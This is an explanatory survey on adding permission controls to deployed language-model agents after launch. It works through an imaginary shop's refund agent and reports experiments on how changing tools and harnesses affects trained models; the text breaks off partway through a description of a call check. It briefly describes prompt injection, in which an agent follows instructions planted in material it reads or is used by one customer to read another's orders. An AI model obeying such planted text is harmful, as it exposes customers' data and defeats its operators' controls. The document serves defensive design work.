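# Retrofitting safety and permission controls into deployed large language model agents

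## What a deployed agent consists of and where controls can be added

A language model agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a software operation, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run that operation with given arguments. Many organisations deployed such agents first and restricted them later. A retrofit is a control that an organisation adds or tightens after deployment. Retrofits range from removing a single tool to retraining the model.

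The model is only one part of a deployed agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) counts memory, external data sources and planning workflows as separate parts. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that document as joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. Usage of "harness" varies, but here it means all the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and memory, carries out the model's calls and returns the results.

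### The agent loop

An imaginary online shop runs a refund agent with four tools: `read_order` fetches an order record, `issue_refund` pays money back, `send_email` writes to any address, and `run_sql` runs any query on the shop's database. The agent also has a persistent memory, where it can save customer notes in one session and read them in a later one.

A customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. The harness builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, the tool schema (the tools' names, arguments and descriptions), the notes on this customer and the new message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a tool call. Here it proposes `read_order` with the order number. The call is only text until the harness runs it. The harness fetches the record, adds it to the history and sends the longer text back to the model, which now proposes `issue_refund`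 for £38, then `send_email` with a confirmation, and finally returns a closing reply, which ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Because every result lengthens the prompt, Codex eventually replaces the history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue, a step called compaction.

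Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, give the loop a simple notation. At step $t$ the model sees a state $s_t$ and produces an action $a_t$:

$$s_t = (p, q, \mathcal{T}_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Here $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ the user's query, $\mathcal{T}_{t-1}$ the history of tool calls so far, and $\pi$ the model. The tool environment, TE, runs the call, returns a result $e_t$, and combines the old history, the call and the result into a new history $\mathcal{T}_t$. The next state is $(p, q, \mathcal{T}_t)$. Under this definition, the harness acts only through $p$ and TE.

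Given that restriction, a retrofit that leaves the model alone and does not turn away the query can change only the text in $p$ and the code of TE. Adding the sentence "never refund more than £50" to $p$ makes the model less likely to propose a refund of £80. A check in TE can block the £80 refund even if the model proposes it. Blocking the refund does not end the run. TE returns a refusal as the result $e_t$, which is added to the history, and the model then chooses its next step. It may give up, ask the customer a question, or try another tool.

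Codex uses both routes. According to Bolin, its harness adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox (an execution environment that limits the files and network addresses a program can reach) and explaining when to ask the user for permission, while the sandbox itself confines the commands. If the user changes the sandbox or the approval mode during a conversation, the harness appends a new message and leaves the earlier one in place, because changing earlier text would invalidate cached computation. The user can therefore impose a stricter rule while the agent is working, but the looser one stays in the model's context.

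### Seven places for a control

On the refund agent, a control can go in at seven points.

| Control point | What the control changes | Example on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The tools that the harness presents and accepts | The shop withdraws `run_sql` |
| Call check | Whether a proposed call runs, given its arguments | The harness refuses an `issue_refund` larger than the order total |
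| Credentials and execution environment | The accounts, files and network addresses within a tool's reach | `run_sql` logs in with a read-only database account |
| Data flow | Where data from a given source may go | Other customers' records may not enter `send_email` |
| Memory | What the agent may store and later read | Notes may hold delivery preferences but no instructions |
| Human approval | Which calls wait for a person | An employee confirms every refund above £50 |
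| Model weights | The model $\pi$ itself | Further training on refund cases under the new rules |

A single goal can be met at several of these points. A shop that no longer trusts `run_sql` can remove the tool, inspect each query, give the tool a database account with fewer permissions, or require an employee to approve each call. These options differ in strength, and some are incomplete on their own. Deleting a tool's description from the prompt only hides the tool, so the harness must also reject any call that still uses its name.

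One reason to restrict this kind of agent is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is possible because such systems do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also passes on a rule of thumb that danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The refund agent does all three, through its order records, customer messages and email tool. One proposal is to forbid the combination. For an email agent, the Forum's suggested limits include sending only to approved recipients. That limit would not fully protect the refund agent, because the attacker may be a customer with an approved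 address who wants to read somebody else's order. The shop would also have to restrict `read_order` and `run_sql` to the records of the customer in the conversation.

### Availability and authorisation

Most of the controls in the table depend on distinguishing tool availability, which is what the agent can invoke, from authorisation, which is what it is allowed to do. The original design of an agent often leaves out this distinction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes four authorisation terms. Authority is the whole range of resources that a person or program may use and effects it may produce. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits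 a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

The refund agent, as first built, has tools available but almost no limits on their use. `issue_refund` accepts any order and any amount, so in practice the agent has the authority to do whatever its tools can do. The shop presumably meant to delegate something narrower, such as "refund damaged goods, up to the price paid, within thirty days". A retrofit has to turn this unwritten permission into rules that software can check.

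Zhou and Zhang sort the mechanisms for doing so into four families, and for each they record what its guarantees depend on:

- **Policy specification and derivation** produces the rules, either from explicit statements or from the task, the organisation's documents and the user's preferences. The rules are only as good as the translation from what people meant.
- **Identity and delegation** establishes who acts on whose behalf and how much authority passes along. For the refund agent, this could be a credential that covers one customer's order and expires with the session. It depends on services that verify the credential and on a sensible choice of its scope.
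- **Action and resource enforcement** checks operations at the point where tools run or resources open, from the arguments of a call down to web requests and operating-system processes. It can stop only the operations that pass through the check.
- **Information-flow control** labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where the labelled data may go. It fails when labels are wrong or get lost on the way.

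The control families work in sequence. A rule has no effect unless it is enforced, and an enforcement point (a place where the system checks a request and can stop it) needs a rule to apply. Retraining the model belongs to none of these families because it changes what the model proposes but doesn't change what the model is authorized to do.

Two older principles of computer security recur throughout the survey. Least privilege means giving an agent no more authority than its task needs. Complete mediation means that every protected operation passes through an enforcement point. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make both harder to apply, because an agent picks its own route to the goal, with different routes needing different permissions, and because one call can trigger effects in several services.

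### Who can change which layer

Few organisations can reach all seven control points. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for security among model developers, deployers who serve agents to users, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose sites and services the agent uses, and users. It argues that guidance for each group should address the layers that group controls. In a retrofit, which control points an organisation can reach depends mainly on how it obtains its model.

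A shop that subscribes to a hosted support product has the least control over the agent, because it can change only the settings the vendor offers. According to Anthropic, for example, users of Claude's apps can choose which tools to enable and set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The vendor keeps control of the harness code and the weights. But the shop owns the systems that the tools connect to, so it can issue a read-only database account or cap refunds in its payment system without asking the vendor. Those limits apply to any request the agent sends.

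A developer who rents a model through an API, a programming interface to a model on the provider's servers, writes the harness and so can work on every point in the table except the weights, which can be changed only through any fine-tuning that the provider sells. The developer also doesn't fully control the prompt. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin explains, the client supplies the tools and instructions, but the server writes the system message and decides the order of the first items in the prompt. Developers have less control over tools from other suppliers, too. Codex's sandbox covers only its own command-line tool, and tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services, have to enforce their own restrictions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a supplier who hosts such a tool remotely can also change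 what it does after the developer has approved it.

An operator running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can add controls at all seven points, including training. Kim and colleagues trained two such models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for their experiments. Such an operator also takes on work that a laboratory may do for its hosted customers, such as monitoring traffic for attacks.

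The laboratory that made a closed model can retrain it, and some laboratories do so to improve security. The Frontier Model Forum mentions reinforcement learning that trains the model to prioritize security in its reasoning, and instruction hierarchies, which set how the model should behave when the system prompt conflicts with text from untrusted users or third parties. This training reaches every customer of the model, but the laboratory does not know each customer's rules, such as a shop's thirty-day limit on refunds, and it cannot revoke the shop's database password.

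### Does the control hold, and what work remains?

Any retrofit raises the separate questions of whether the control holds regardless of what the model does and how much useful work the agent still completes under it.

How reliably a control holds depends mainly on whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. A read-only database account is deterministic and refuses every write, whatever led to the request, while a classifier that looks for injected instructions is probabilistic and catches only some of them. Anthropic makes the same distinction between controls in the environment, which aim to set a hard boundary on what the agent can reach, and defences in the model, which "shape only what the agent tends to do". The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends deterministic limits outside the agent's reasoning loop. It adds that deterministic controls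 alone may not balance security and usefulness well, so developers may combine both types.

A deterministic check can still miss its purpose. Suppose the shop adds a firm £50 limit to `issue_refund` and leaves `run_sql` with write access. The limit works perfectly on the tool it guards, and the agent can still enter a refund of £500 straight into the payments table. That is a failure of complete mediation. A rule can also lose content between the policy and the software. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a formula:

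$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

$P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it, $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ the effects that these let through, and $\alpha$ a translation of those effects into the policy's terms. The right-hand side is the set of effects that the policy allows, so the condition means that the software lets through only what the policy permits. If the shop's policy is "email only the customer who placed the order" but the credential grants permission to send mail in general, the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver to a stranger. A program can verify the condition only if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are in a suitably limited formal language, the translation covers every effect, and no path bypasses the checks.

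Even a control that meets this standard does not prevent harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to a request for information from the US standards institute NIST, describes agents that cause such harm without having been attacked. For example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets, although the user meant only the overlap. Similarly, the refund agent could pass every check and still pay £38 to a customer who was not entitled to it.

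Another weakness of the formula is that software can satisfy it by blocking every call, so the second question needs its own measure. This is usually the task success rate, the share of test tasks that an agent completes correctly. The answers to the two questions can differ widely, as when a person has to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such an agent saves little time and that its user could just as easily have done the job without it.

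A fall in the success rate can have two causes, and another condition from Zhou and Zhang helps to tell them apart. Write $\Pi_q(g)$ for the plans that reach a goal $g$ at an acceptable quality $q$, $A(\rho)$ for the permissions that a plan $\rho$ requires, and $G$ for the permissions the agent has. The task remains possible if

$$\text{some } \rho \in \Pi_q(g) \text{ satisfies } A(\rho) \subseteq G$$

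Suppose a customer asks for the total of last year's refunds, and the shop has just withdrawn `run_sql`. If the customer's notes list the order numbers, the agent can call `read_order` on each and add up the refunds. If they don't, no permitted plan exists, and a better model would fail too. The shop can then either widen the agent's permissions or add a new, narrower tool. When a permitted plan exists, the model still has to find it while working with tools and refusals it may never have seen in training. Its success depends partly on how closely its training tied it to one harness. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models did better under a harness that had been in place during their training.

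## How training ties a model to its harness

Developers improve a language model's tool use through post-training, meaning all training after the initial training on text. Post-training usually takes place in one harness, with one set of tools and one style of feedback. A retrofit changes that harness, and the model may then use tools less well. Model–harness coupling is the degree to which a model's performance depends on the harness it was trained in.

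### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the model attempted each task eight times. A completed task earned 10 points, and every invalid tool call cost 0.1. One of their two training algorithms, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives attempt $i$ the value

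$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R^i$ is the attempt's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. A positive value raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in that attempt, and a negative value lowers it. If two attempts score 10 and six score 0, the mean is 2.5, and training reinforces everything in the two successes, including any wasted steps. The other algorithm, group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), also compares individual steps that start from the same situation, so a poor step in a successful attempt can still count against the model.

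Suppose a laboratory trained the model behind the refund agent in this way. The successful attempts contain calls to `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, and training makes that exact text more likely after prompts that resemble the training prompts. The score covers both the decision to pay a refund and the spelling of the call, so training reinforces them together. Similarly, if `read_order` always returned the refundable balance during training, the model had no reason to learn to look it up elsewhere. If the training harness used compaction, the model learned to continue from that kind of summary.

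In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) exclude tool outputs and hook messages from the training objective, so the model is not trained to reproduce them. Hooks are pieces of harness code that run at set moments and give the model feedback. But the tool outputs and hook messages remain in the state $s_t$ from which the model chooses its next action, so its choices come to depend on them.

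Training by imitation can have a similar effect. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned smaller models on recorded runs of larger ones in two harnesses. One of the larger models, Qwen3.5-397B, occasionally called tools that one of the harnesses, OpenHands, did not define. The researchers discarded every run with such a call, so the smaller models were trained only on calls that were valid in the harness used for each recording.

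To measure coupling, it helps to separate two quantities. Tang and colleagues write $J(\theta, H)$ for the expected success rate on unseen tasks of a model with weights $\theta$ under harness $H$. Let $\theta_H$ be the weights that result from training under $H$. When an organisation replaces $H$ with $H'$, the quantities are

$$\text{change} = J(\theta_H, H') - J(\theta_H, H)$$

$$\text{forgone gain} = J(\theta_{H'}, H') - J(\theta_H, H')$$

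An organisation can measure how the retrofit changes its agent's performance by running the agent on the same tasks before and after. Measuring how much better a model trained with the new harness throughout would perform requires training a second model.

### A better harness added after training

Kim and colleagues trained that second model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They turned the household's commands into 13 tools, trained on 3,553 tasks and tested on 274 others. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family.

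The researchers built three harnesses. The minimal one describes each tool in a single line and returns only what the agent observes. The intermediate one also lists, with every result, the tools that would work at that moment. The rich one also explains each tool's preconditions and purpose, and reports what the agent is carrying. The extra information helps even without training. The untrained 7B model completed 7.4% of tasks under the minimal harness and 29.0% under the rich one, and GPT-5 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, rose from 28.1% to 68.3%.

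The next table compares the minimal and rich harnesses after training. The third column is for models trained under the minimal harness and tested under the rich one.

| Model and algorithm | Minimal harness throughout | Rich harness added after training | Rich harness throughout | Forgone gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 10.1 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6% | 67.6% | 82.1% | 14.5 |
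| 7B, GRPO | 55.6% | 55.4% | 77.9% | 22.5 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 4.7 |

With the extra information, the trained agent's success rate hardly moved, from 55.6% to 55.4%, so the 22.5-point gap does not mean that the agent got worse. Before training, the same model had gained more than 20 points from that information.

In one type of task, the agent must examine an object in light by picking it up and switching on a lamp. The untrained 7B model completed 18.3% of these tasks under the minimal harness, but none after GRPO training under that harness. The trained model still completed none when the researchers added the rich harness, which includes the information that switching on the lamp while holding the object completes the task. A model trained with the rich harness from the start completed 86.0%.

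The same 7B model missed out on only 4.7 points when trained with GiGPO. It had less to gain because it already solved 81.0% of tasks under the minimal harness, but the result also shows that the strength of coupling depends on how training assigns credit, as well as on the model and harness.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the mismatch by training the 3B models from the minimal harness for another 100 steps under the new one, a fifth of the original training length. With GiGPO and the rich harness, success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, which closed just over half of the gap to the 82.1% achieved by a model trained with that harness throughout. Under the intermediate harness, success rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained with it throughout. The GRPO models also improved under the rich harness, from 59.6% to 63.3%, but remained below the 69.7% achieved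 by training with it throughout. Short retraining helped in every case but left a gap, and the gain varied too much to predict from the number of training steps.

### Renamed and regrouped tools

A retrofit often changes the tools themselves, for example when an organisation replaces several direct tools with one gateway that checks every request. Kim and colleagues tested how such a change affects the model by altering only the tool schema. In the mild version, they renamed each tool and argument, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. In the strong version, they also merged the 13 tools into five, so that the same call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The agent could still perform every operation, and the prompt described the new schema, but the environment rejected calls in the old form.

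| Model | Harness in training and test | Original schema | Renamed tools | Regrouped tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | Minimal | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | Minimal | 56.0% | 19.7% | 5.2% |
| 3B, GRPO | Rich | 69.7% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| 7B, untrained | Minimal | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| 7B, GRPO | Minimal | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| 7B, GRPO | Rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| 7B, GiGPO | Minimal | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
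| 7B, GiGPO | Rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

For the untrained models, the harness column shows only the harness used in the test. After regrouping, the success rate of the 7B model trained with GRPO under the minimal harness fell 53 points to 2.7%, below the 13.5% of the same model without training. The model had lost the skill it gained in training and some of the flexibility it had before. For the 3B model, new names alone cut success from 56.0% to 19.7%.

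After regrouping, every model trained under the rich harness lost fewer points than its counterpart trained under the minimal one. The same was true after renaming, except for the 7B model trained with GRPO, which lost 3.1 points when trained under the rich harness and 1.3 when trained under the minimal one. The intermediate harness gave mixed results. With GRPO, the 7B model trained under it kept 63.6% after regrouping, compared with 53.0% for the model trained under the rich harness. With GiGPO, the intermediate harness offered little protection, and success fell from 83.0% to 37.8%.

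Kim and colleagues examined the failed calls of the 7B model trained with GiGPO. After regrouping, 81.2% of its calls under the minimal harness and 75.1% under the intermediate one had an invalid format. Some, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, belonged to neither the old schema nor the new one. The model trained under the rich harness wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid format, but about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a closed container. Adapting therefore requires using the new tools in the right order as well as formatting calls correctly.

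The researchers repeated the schema test on WebShop, a simulated online store, by splitting the general `Click` tool into five specialised ones. The 3B model trained with GiGPO under a sparse harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, and its average number of turns rose from 5.0 to 10.6. A version trained with a harness that also listed the options already selected fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. Because of the extra turns, an agent that succeeds may still cost twice as much to run.

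These results support a narrow conclusion. Kim and colleagues note that their main analysis uses one environment, two small models and two algorithms, and they limit their findings to small and medium-sized open models trained for bounded workflows. Their richer harnesses also contain information that is hard to obtain elsewhere. The list of tools that would work at each step comes from the ALFWorld simulator, which tracks the full state of the household. A shop's harness can list the calls that the shop's policy permits, but it often cannot determine in advance which ones will succeed.

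### Removing tools that were present in training

Tang and colleagues tested the opposite operation on software repair, where an agent receives a bug report and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, starting with a harness that offered only a command line. During training, a second AI model analyzed its attempts and proposed new tools and hooks. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, without lowering the other. The final harness had eight tools and five hooks. A comparison model received the same kind of written repair guidance in training but had only the command line.

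The researchers then tested both models with and without the added tools and hooks, and removed the written guidance in every test. The table gives success rates on three sets of repair tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

| Harness in training | Harness in test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | Command line only | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
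| Command line only | Added tools and hooks | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Added tools and hooks | Command line only | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Added tools and hooks | Added tools and hooks | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

The model trained with the tools and hooks scored 4.7 to 7.7 points lower without them. Only part of that loss comes from coupling, because the tools also raised scores by 2.0 to 5.3 points for the model that had never used them. Coupling accounts for the difference between the two models' gains, which was 2.5 points across all 1,442 tasks (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2).

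When tested without its tools, the model also did no worse than the model that never had them. Under the plain harness, the two differed by 0.7 points across all tasks, and the confidence interval included zero. Both remained well above the untrained model, which solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The result was much milder than the collapse in ALFWorld. One likely reason is that the command line was available in both training and testing, so the model kept a familiar way to do the work.

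Some of the loss may come from work that had moved out of the model and into the harness. In the second half of training, with the tools held fixed, the model ran fewer tests on its own repairs. The average fell from 2.83 test runs per attempt to 1.21, although the harness supplied a testing tool and reminders. The second AI model responded by changing the tool that prepares the finished repair, so that it ran related tests automatically. An organisation that later withdrew this tool for security reasons would also withdraw those tests. The model could still run tests from the command line, but training had not maintained the habit. (Test runs also declined in training with the plain harness, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.)

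Tang and colleagues report another case of dependence on support that later disappears. They trained one model with hints that named the file to change and the exact edit. The hints sharply raised its success in training and made its attempts 40.8% shorter than those of a model trained without them. Once the hints were removed, it solved 45.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.8% for the model trained without them. A model trained with guidance that explained how a repair works, without naming any code, solved 52.2% after the guidance was removed. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the model without guidance had twice as many training attempts. But the difference between the two kinds of guidance suggests that how much a model loses when support is removed depends on which part of the task the support covered. The exact hints had let the model skip finding the relevant code,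 which it had to do itself in the test.

All these figures come from one 9-billion-parameter model and one type of work. Tang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs.

### Calls to tools that are missing

A model can also call a tool that its current harness does not define. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports 860 such calls in public logs from a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the tool was `apply_patch`, which edits files. Mavrin attributes the calls to the model's training, where the tool was built in. The failure disappeared when he added the Codex version of `apply_patch`.

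To find other tools of this kind, Mavrin gave gpt-oss passages of reasoning from earlier runs but no tool definitions, and recorded what it tried to call. It called `container.exec`, which runs a command, in 4.8% of 651 cases, and a tool that prints a directory listing in 3.4%. Calls that recur without a definition are better evidence of training than the model's own account of its tools, which was much less reliable. When asked, the model named more than 170 tools in one family, most of them in under 2% of answers, and described some that it never called in any experiment, such as `write_file`.

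The position of the tool definitions in the prompt also mattered. OpenAI's guide puts them in the developer message, the part of the prompt for an application's instructions. Mavrin found that the model called the tools reliably only after he moved the definitions to the system message. With the definitions there, it called the directory tool in 98.6% of relevant tests, compared with 29.4% with no definitions. When he defined the three main tools for reading and searching files, the model also stopped using variant names for them. Someone who runs the model on their own servers can move the definitions, but a customer of a hosted service may not be able to if the provider writes the system message.

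Mavrin also wrote a harness that uses Harmony, the message format OpenAI trained the model on, without converting messages to the more common chat format. With its native tools and format, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. At medium effort, it solved 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%.

gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% but a leaderboard score of 26%. Mavrin describes this 36-point gap as the expected effect of a mismatched harness. That claim goes further than his experiments, which reproduced scores only for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Changing the tools and the message format together was enough to recover that model's published performance, but his results don't show how much each change contributed. He also cites a smaller gap for another open model, Devstral Small 2, which scored 68.0%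 with its maker's harness and 56.4% with the leaderboard's.

### When a change of harness helps

Changing the harness after training can improve a model's performance. The clearest example among these studies is Orchard-Claw, a personal assistant for email, calendars and similar office work that Peng and colleagues trained from a 30-billion-parameter model. In a simple harness that alternates reasoning and tool calls, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 59.6% of test tasks. When the researchers moved it to a stronger harness, ZeroClaw, without retraining it, that figure rose to 73.9%. The share of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded rose from 31.7% to 41.0%.

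The model that Tang and colleagues trained with only a command line also improved when it received tools it had never seen. Both results count against the view that a trained model works only in its original harness. They are still consistent with coupling, because a better harness can help a model more than its unfamiliarity hurts, and the model that Tang and colleagues trained with the tools gained more from them than the command-line model did.

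The tools are also useful to models that did not train while they were being developed. Tang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the 9B model with the final tools and hooks fixed from the start. It solved 56.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57.6% for the model whose attempts had shaped the harness. An operator who retrains a model can therefore reuse a good harness.

It is unclear how far the more severe results apply to larger models, because these three groups trained only models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also tested three models that they had not trained on ALFWorld. Of these, GPT-5 Mini gained the most, 40 points, when they gave it fuller tool descriptions and status information. This suggests that a more capable model makes better use of instructions in the prompt, which should also help it with an unfamiliar schema. The evidence is indirect, however,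 because the researchers tested GPT-5 Mini only under the original schema and did not study how its own training had shaped it.

### Error messages and recovery

When a changed harness rejects a call, the agent's next step depends on the information in the error message. In ALFWorld, a call in the wrong format returned "Invalid tool format", and a well-formed call that was impossible at that moment returned "Nothing happens". Neither message gave the correct form or suggested another action. The prompt contained the new schema, but the models trained under the sparser harnesses often failed to use it and kept inventing names. With up to 50 turns per task, they had room to recover if they had understood the error.

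Mavrin's harness distinguishes more kinds of error, with separate errors for an unknown tool, an unknown argument and arguments that it cannot parse. It lets the model retry a faulty call up to ten times, and ends a run only for problems that a retry cannot solve, such as a history that exceeds the model's limit. Mavrin reports that gpt-oss, given its native tools, rarely departed from the expected format and recovered on a retry when it did. He did not test the error messages separately, so the familiar tools may partly explain the recoveries.

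In the closest example to a permission refusal, from Tang and colleagues, the environment blocked certain commands of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The model sometimes issued these commands to undo its own edits. The researchers added a tool, `restore_file`, which returns a single file to its original state, and a hook that recommends the tool after a blocked command, at most twice per run. With these additions and some new instructions, the success rate was 3.9% higher in relative terms than with the previous harness. The comparison used 184 attempts per harness and no test of statistical significance. It also tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show the effect of the hook's message alone.

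More feedback can reduce an agent's success rate. Tang and colleagues rejected a rule that prompted the model for another test whenever the automatic selection produced no evidence, because the success rate fell by 2.3% in relative terms. They also rejected a tool for reading several passages of code at once, together with a hook that prompted the model to summarise its thinking, because the rate fell by 5.1%. Extra instructions use up turns and context and can distract from the task.

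For a retrofit, this evidence favours refusals that state the reason and name a permitted alternative. If the refund agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £50, the refusal could state the limit and offer to pass the case to an employee. "Request denied" alone doesn't show whether the problem was the order number, the amount or the tool.

### What applies to permission controls

None of these experiments added a permission control to a trained agent. Kim and colleagues changed the information in the harness and the form of the tools, but left every household operation available. Peng and colleagues moved a model to another harness. Tang and colleagues removed tools but left the command line, so the agent could still read, edit and test the code. Mavrin supplied a missing tool and restored the format used in training. The block on Git commands was a real restriction, but it was already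 in place during training, so it was not a retrofit.

The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a spending limit or an approval step would reduce performance. The 22.5-point gap, in particular, measures help that a model failed to use. A permission control usually takes options away, which makes some tasks impossible however the model was trained. The experiments do show how a model may react to a control's side effects, such as new tool names, missing tools and unfamiliar refusals.

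These results also show that coupling affects an agent's usefulness but not the strength of an external check. The format check in ALFWorld is a simple deterministic control. It rejected every malformed call from every model, including the 81.2% of calls that one trained model got wrong, but that agent's success rate collapsed. An organisation that looks only at blocked calls might mistake this result for a successful retrofit.

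The mechanism suggests that controls that leave the tool schema unchanged should disturb a model least, although none of these studies compared controls. Examples are a read-only database account and a refund limit inside `issue_refund`, which leave the model's prompt the same until a call fails. Withdrawing `run_sql` changes the schema, and the model may keep calling the missing tool, as gpt-oss did with `apply_patch`. Each such call wastes a turn even if the harness rejects it safely. Merging the refund agent's four tools into one `customer_service` tool with an `action` argument would resemble the regrouping that did the most damage in ALFWorld.

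An organisation can often avoid that last change. To route all requests through one gateway, it can keep the old tool names in the schema and have the harness translate each call before the gateway checks it. Complete mediation depends on the path a request takes, not on the name the model uses for the operation. The harness may therefore also accept variant names, such as `find` for `search`, provided both reach the same check.

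This approach requires some knowledge of the tools and format the model was trained with, and developers do not always publish these details. Mavrin had to reconstruct them for gpt-oss from logs and repeated tests, even though its weights are public. Customers of a closed model can look for the same signs in the agent's logs, such as repeated calls to undefined tools or arguments missing from the schema. If such calls are frequent, adding the new restriction to a tool that keeps the familiar name may take less work than introducing a tool with a new name.

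The other remedy, for those who can change the weights, is further training. It can familiarise the model with the new schema and its refusals, or also reward a preference for tools with low privileges. The ALFWorld results suggest that a small amount of training recovers some of the loss, but they come from a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to use additional help. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the same amount would teach a model to work well within tighter permissions.

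## Limiting which tools an agent can call

An organisation can restrict an agent's tool use by removing a tool, replacing it with a narrower one, checking the arguments of each call, or checking each call against earlier ones. These methods differ in precision and in how much they change the model's inputs. Input changes matter because a trained model can lose much of its skill when its tool schema changes.

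### What each restriction changes for the model

If the shop removes `run_sql`, the schema lists three tools instead of four from the next session on, and nothing in the prompt explains the missing tool. If the shop instead replaces `run_sql` with a tool that accepts a year as input and returns the current customer's total refunds for that year, the agent can still look up that total, but the model has to work with an unfamiliar name, description and result.

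An argument check doesn't change the schema, so the model's input changes only when the harness refuses a call. The same is true of a check against earlier calls, but those refusals are harder for the model to predict. For example, the harness may accept a £300 refund at step 3 and refuse an identical call at step 9 because the first refund covered the full value of the order.

Removing a tool or credential from an agent is the easiest restriction to verify. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a form of removal in which a language model picked the tools a task needed and hid the rest. The agent completed fewer tasks than it did under rules on tool arguments, and more attacks succeeded, because this defence either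 withheld a tool entirely or allowed every use of it.

Some systems filter the tool list at every step, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). This brings an agent closer to least privilege but keeps changing the schema, so a trained model will probably work better with a fixed list and permission checks on its tool calls.

Many deployed agents have a tool list and no further check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default all three limit the set of tools but do not authorise each call. Mellafe Zuvic argues that such defaults confuse exposing a tool with authorising its use. An agent built on them is a natural candidate for an added check on each call.

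### How a call check works

A call check runs after the model proposes a call and before the tool executes. A developer can usually add one without rewriting the agent. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which removes unnecessary personal data from arguments, wraps the tool functions themselves, intercepts requests on their way to a Model Context Protocol server, or places a proxy around each LangChain tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses a hook in Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi triggers the hook before running each call, and a handler can block the call and send the model a reason.

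Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund of £620 and the shop's limit is £500. Under Progent's procedure, the check runs as follows:

1. The harness intercepts the proposed call and reads it as a tool name with arguments, here `issue_refund`, an order number and 620.
2. It collects the rules for `issue_refund` and puts prohibitions before permissions.
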